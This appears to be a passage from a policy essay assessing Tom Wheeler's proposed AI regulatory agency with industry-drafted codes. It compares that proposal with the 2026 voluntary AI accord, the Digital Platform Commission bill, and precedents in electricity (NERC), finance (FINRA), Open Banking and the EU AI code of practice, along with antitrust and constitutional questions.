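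Wheeler did not object to companies setting technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, which governs how AI models connect to outside tools. But he thought governments might use such standards to appear to act while leaving the companies' conduct unregulated. He wanted the same process to cover access to computing power, connections for application developers, and audits of how companies behave.

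Wheeler (2026) returned to the subject that September in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, arguing that AI labs' decisions have to be oriented toward the public interest. President Trump and the heads of several AI companies then took almost the opposite approach, signing a voluntary accord on September 29 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed it, as did Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

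Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Lina Khan told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure".

Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is a serious flaw even if the auditors are honest, because they would assess whether a company's controls work, but the company would choose those controls. A company that promised very little could easily pass its audit. Under Wheeler's procedure, public members would help decide what the company had to achieve, and the agency could punish it for falling short.

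The accord has some advantages over his plan. Companies can start on it immediately, while Congress would have to pass a law before Wheeler's agency could open its first consultation. The accord also says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and the audits could give drafters evidence if Congress ever did so. It may also have some legal force, because the FTC can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice. But that depends on the FTC, and Khan doubts the agency's independence from the president, who is a party to the accord.

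### The Digital Platform Commission bill

A version of Wheeler's proposal reached Congress before he applied it to AI. In May 2023, two days after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Democratic senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill to create a Digital Platform Commission with authority over digital platforms and AI.

The senators discussed the bill with Wheeler at the Brookings launch of *Techlash* that October. Wheeler said its most important feature was how the new agency would work, using agile behavioral codes instead of rigid rules. Bennet called Wheeler the "progenitor" of the idea and said the bill included a panel of experts from industry to inform the commission's work. The bill, like the 2020 paper, calls this panel a Code Council.

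Both senators wanted a permanent agency because they thought Congress could not keep up by passing one law at a time. Bennet also conceded that government could not afford the experts it needed, and hoped some would join because they believed in the mission. This is a problem for Wheeler's procedure, because the agency's staff must research each problem, support the drafters, watch the market and review the finished code. If the agency is short of staff, a code is most likely to be held up at the review, which has no deadline.

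Michael Nelson, who worked on telecommunications policy in the Clinton White House, told the panel there was "a one in a thousand-chance" of a comprehensive digital agency. He recalled that the White House wrote a slim telecommunications bill in 1994, and that each part of the industry then added language to hold back the others. The lawsuits over the resulting act took another seven years. Cecilia Kang of *The New York Times*, who moderated, asked whether the senators had any Republican support for their bill, and neither named a Republican backer.

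The 2023 bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. Welch and Bennet are now reviving the proposal, according to *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create 'Digital FCC'* (Keith, 2026). It is not law, and political conditions have hardly improved. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. The current Congress ends in January 2027, after which supporters of the commission will have to reintroduce their bill.

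## How similar systems have worked in electricity, finance, banking and European AI law

Congress has never created the agency Wheeler proposed, so the best evidence on how it would perform comes from industries with similar systems. The 2020 Shorenstein Center paper cites two American self-regulatory organizations, which are industry bodies that write or enforce rules for their members under a government agency's supervision. It also cites a British scheme for sharing bank data. The European Union has since produced a code of practice for AI models, which is the closest parallel to Wheeler's proposal.

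### Electricity: voluntary policies, then a blackout

The power industry formed the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, and for decades NERC issued voluntary policies for keeping the grid stable. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, operators missed the warning signs because their alarm software had failed, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found that companies had violated several NERC policies, but nobody could punish them. In 2005, Congress made reliability standards mandatory.

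The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts electric reliability standards and submits them to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Under the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* (2014), FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a particular subject, but it cannot edit a standard. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition. Both can fine companies, though NERC's fines are subject to FERC's review. Wheeler's commissioners would have more power than FERC, since they could amend a code line by line.

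FERC approved the first 83 standards in March 2007 and they took effect that June, less than two years after the law but almost four years after the blackout. NERC had a head start because it adapted many of them from its voluntary policies. Standards for newer problems have taken longer. After a storm in February 2021 left millions of Texans without power, it took two years for FERC to approve a stricter winter standard for power plants, and it ordered NERC to fix parts of it. FERC did the same with a second version in 2024 and approved a third in September 2025. The process might have been faster if FERC could edit the standards itself.

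The need for industry agreement adds to the delay. Utilities, generators, electricity users and other groups vote on each draft. According to NERC's *Potential Options for Transforming the Reliability Standards Development Framework* (2025), the pool of voters shrank by 15 percent between 2017 and 2024, and the two groups for electricity users are chronically short of members. In 2024 the voters could not agree on standards that FERC had ordered, and NERC's board twice had to finish them, using a power it had held for more than a decade but never used. The board approved a new process in February 2026, according to Mitchell's *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*.

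Wheeler's six-month limit would keep his Code Council from arguing for years, but it wouldn't make the members agree, so his agency would probably have to write rules alone more often than he expects.

North America has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003, probably in part because of mandatory standards. A failure in 2011 still cut power to about 2.7 million customers in the Southwest. NERC thinks its process has worked for traditional risks, which it sums up as "trees, training, and tools", but needs major changes to deal with newer risks, which have more in common with AI.

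### Finance: faster rules and uneven supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) comes closer to the speed Wheeler wants. It oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, which must belong to it to trade securities for customers. FINRA drafts the rules, and the SEC approves them. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar a broker, who can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

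Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes two tracks for changing a rule. A minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision goes through public comment first and often takes a few months. The SEC's legal deadline is at most 240 days after it publishes a proposal. Wheeler could copy the fast track and the deadline, since his procedure has neither.

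The SEC's supervision of FINRA has been the weak point. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required GAO to review it, and in 2012 GAO found that the level of oversight had varied. According to the Shorenstein Center paper, GAO wanted the SEC to examine how FINRA reviews its own rules and to manage the risk that those rules don't work. In 2015, GAO found that the SEC still had improvements to make. FINRA also failed to catch Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous fraud from inside a member firm. But the SEC missed the fraud too, despite receiving detailed warnings about Madoff, so the case is weak evidence on whether self-regulation is worse than direct regulation.

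Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, would apply this approach to AI. Congress would require the largest developers to join the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, and a new agency would approve its safety rules. For example, if an AI model scored above a set threshold on a test for biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. The forum could update the tests immediately, and the agency could later reverse the changes.

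This is quicker than Wheeler's plan, but it gives the companies more power because every member would have a seat on the board. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members. FINRA can expel a small broker with little effect on anyone else, but expelling one of a dozen AI developers could disrupt thousands of businesses that use its models, and both the developer and the regulator would know that.

Google has proposed a milder version. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) calls for an industry-backed organization, under federal oversight, to set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify audits. The audits would be voluntary, and FINRA would not work if participation were voluntary.

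### Open Banking: a narrow order that took three years

In 2016 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the country's nine largest banks to let customers share their account data with competitors. An earlier initiative had failed because the industry would not cooperate. The banks had to create and pay for a body to write common standards for the software interfaces that other companies use to access the data. The CMA appointed a trustee to run the body. The trustee could impose a standard when the banks disagreed, and the CMA kept the power to enforce its order.

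The interfaces became widely usable only in late summer 2019. Over the next year regulators authorized just under 200 outside services, 70 of which were operating by mid-2020. Another 90 banks adopted the standards to take part, though the order did not cover them. By July 2025 Open Banking had about 15 million users, according to the body that runs it. That is a success, though it took nearly a decade. Supervision was a problem here too, and the trustee, Imran Gulamhuseinwala, resigned in 2021 after an independent investigation criticized the body's governance and working culture.

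The Shorenstein Center paper contrasts Open Banking with the EU's payment services directive, which told banks what to do but not how, and so produced no common interface. The directive was an effects-based rule, the kind Wheeler usually recommends, although he and his co-authors call it a "traditional top-down" approach. Open Banking worked better because someone decided the technical details. For the same reason, Wheeler's plan to give competitors access to AI models and computing power will probably need detailed interfaces as well as fair terms.

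Britain has been slower to extend the idea to large technology companies. A government-commissioned review led by the economist Jason Furman recommended a code of competitive conduct for them in March 2019, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did not get the necessary powers until January 2025.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and, for the most powerful models, reduce serious risks. The code of practice explains how a company can meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

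The European Commission appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to write the code. They took comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies, researchers and civil society groups, and published several drafts. The work began in September 2024 and ended in July 2025, about two months late. The Commission and the member states then approved the result. Ten months is close to the nine Wheeler allows for drafting and comment, which suggests his timetable is realistic.

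Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, objected that model developers had separate workshops with the drafters. The developers thought the drafts asked too much. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan of Meta called the requirements "unworkable and technically infeasible", and Google's Kent Walker called them a "step in the wrong direction", according to GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*.

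Google signed the final version anyway, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. So an independent drafter can get most of a reluctant industry to accept a code when the alternative is for each company to prove compliance on its own. This supports Wheeler's belief that companies cooperate when they expect to be regulated if they don't. But the EU got companies' expertise by consulting them, so they may not need half the seats on a drafting body.

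The Commission did not gain the power to fine model developers until August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to judge how well the Commission will use this power. The first difficult case will probably involve a company like Meta, which must follow the law but never agreed to follow the code.

Wheeler admires the European approach. He told Frazier and colleagues that the EU's laws on digital markets and services state what behaviour is expected and make companies show how they meet it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ex-US media regulator Tom Wheeler*, quotes him as saying in November, "I think we have a lot to learn from the EU." Wheeler (2026), in *Tenth Anniversary of EU Open Internet Regulation*, had told a Brussels audience in January that European telecommunications regulators had shown him how to combine central guidance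 with decentralized enforcement, so that countries could have compatible rules without identical ones.

For general-purpose AI, however, the EU chose central enforcement by the Commission. That makes sense because a handful of developers sell the same models in every member state. It is also closer to the single American agency Wheeler wants than to the EU arrangement he praised.

In his July 2026 Brookings essay on the G7, Wheeler also suggests two models for enforcing AI standards internationally. They could work like the standards on money laundering, where financial markets shun countries that don't comply, or like the Basel III rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce. Wheeler says G7 leaders created the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis, but central bankers founded it in 1974. The earlier date weakens his case slightly, because the committee had decades of practice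 before it wrote Basel III.

### Whether companies would control the drafting

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. On the Lawfare podcast, Alan Rozenshtein asked Wheeler whether AI regulation might help large companies at the expense of new ones, particularly since the cost of computing power already favours a few firms. Wheeler replied that the concentration in hardware was the important issue. He mocked big companies for worrying about how rules affect small competitors they spend every day trying to destroy, then moved on to his case for flexible rules.

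He was probably right about the companies' motives, but he did not answer the question, because large companies can dislike regulation in general and still shape a particular rule to suit themselves. The Code Council's design is a better answer than his, since public members would hold half the seats and the commissioners could change its draft.

NERC's experience shows how this protection could fail. Electricity users have their own places in NERC's voting system but don't fill them, presumably because following technical standards is hard work that few of them are paid to do. On the Code Council, industry members could draw on their employers' large research departments, while public members would rely on the agency's staff, which might be too small. Wheeler should at least propose paying the public members and giving them their own experts.

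Thomas argues well that the risk of regulatory capture is no reason to reject the whole idea, because AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying and a formal process would let outsiders see what they ask for. He also thinks compliance costs would hardly matter to a company spending billions of dollars on a model. That is fair for the frontier developers he wants to regulate, but Wheeler's codes would also cover much smaller companies. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry, and Wheeler could require the same of the Council.

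### Safety agreements and antitrust law

Competitors who meet to write safety rules could also agree to compete less. Wheeler and Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, addressed this risk in *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings, 2024). They supported the FTC and Justice Department investigations into deals between AI companies, but wanted the agencies to say clearly that companies may cooperate on safety.

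Wheeler and Levin begin with *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), in which the Supreme Court warned that the threat of criminal punishment could scare businesses away from legitimate cooperation. Because waiting for courts to decide which AI agreements are legal would take too long, they suggest a statement like the one the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2014 on cyberattacks. The agencies said that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, because such information is very different from prices or business plans. They would have the government supervise the safety work and exclude anything that affects "prices, output, or competitive intensity".

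That exclusion is too strict for many useful safety rules. If every developer agrees to test its models for three months before release, the agreement delays new products and reduces competition, partly by design. Thomas argues that companies neglect safety because they fear losing customers to a faster rival. A rule that removes this fear has to limit how they compete. The 2014 statement covered only information sharing and wasn't binding, so it would give companies little protection for such an agreement.

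A law that gave a public agency the final decision would protect them better. Congress gave FINRA this kind of legal basis. Even so, supervision did not stop brokers from cheating. In 1994 economists found that dealers on Nasdaq almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and increased their profits. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police these dealers, who were its members. The SEC later required more public representation on its governing board. Wheeler's Council would need public members who can recognize when a safety rule mainly protects profits, and antitrust officials should read its drafts.

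### What the courts would allow

The Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set binding rules for their competitors. Four years later it accepted a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a government commission set them. The Court used the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) to uphold a system in which a private company helps the FCC calculate the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. The system was allowed because the company only advises the FCC, which makes the final decision.

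Wheeler's Council should pass this test easily, because the agency would make every final decision. The agency's power to amend codes may matter a great deal. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a private regulator for horse racing, partly because the FTC could not change the regulator's rules. Congress then gave the FTC that power. FINRA's enforcement power is harder to defend in court. In 2024 another appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Thomas's AI body could face similar challenges if it suspended a model on its own authority.

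The courts are more likely to object to what the agency does with its power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides an issue of great economic or political importance. Wheeler (2023), in *Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation*, was hopeful about bipartisan work in Congress and about the voluntary commitments the White House had negotiated with AI companies and the FTC was to enforce. The doctrine is a good reason to prefer a new law to a broad reading of the FTC's 1914 statute. But a law that only told the agency to enforce a duty of care might not be clear enough to support an action such as banning the release of a model.

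The history of the FCC's net neutrality rules shows the risk of relying on an unclear statute. The commission adopted the rules in 2015, when Wheeler was chairman, to require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. An appeals court upheld them in 2016, deferring to the FCC's reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), and in January 2025 another appeals court threw out a later version of the rules because it read the law differently. Congress should therefore name the subjects that codes may cover, as well as giving the agency Wheeler proposes explicit discretion.

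Independence is the hardest problem to fix by drafting a better law. A 1935 precedent allowed Congress to protect members of some commissions from dismissal over policy. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several commissions while they challenged their dismissals, and it agreed in *Trump v. Slaughter* to consider whether to overrule the precedent. Without that protection, a president could dismiss commissioners for approving a code that a favored company disliked. In February 2025 Trump also ordered independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review. If that order applied to behavioral codes, it would add a stage to a procedure meant to be quick.

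### The case for codes that nobody enforces

Adam Thierer thinks new technology overwhelms both Congress and its agencies. He prefers soft law, which includes nonbinding guidelines, technical standards and codes of conduct that companies, officials and outside groups work out together. Companies can adopt these without waiting for Congress and change them when they turn out to be wrong. Officials can still use existing law against fraud, discrimination or dangerous products. City Journal likewise calls self-regulation the path with "the best prospect for sensible measures" on AI.

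The record of these four systems gives Thierer more support than Wheeler admits. NERC could issue mandatory standards quickly in 2007 because engineers had spent decades developing voluntary ones. Ninety banks joined Open Banking without being ordered to. Soft law also avoids most of the constitutional problems that an AI agency would face. A mistake in a voluntary code does less damage than one in a binding rule, because a company with a better idea can ignore the code.

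Self-regulation fails when following the code costs a company more than it gains. Utilities saved money by trimming fewer trees, and other people paid for the blackout. Large British banks had no reason to help competitors take their customers. City Journal quotes a writer who complained in 1881 that the railroads had outgrown the government, but Congress created a railroad commission in 1887 because self-regulation had not satisfied the public.

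Soft law is therefore a good way to start when nobody knows what a sensible AI rule would be, and it may be enough for technical standards that companies need anyway. But it works poorly when a developer would have to delay a profitable model. Wheeler is right to want enforcement in those cases, and his proposed agency could start by turning voluntary practices that have worked into binding rules.
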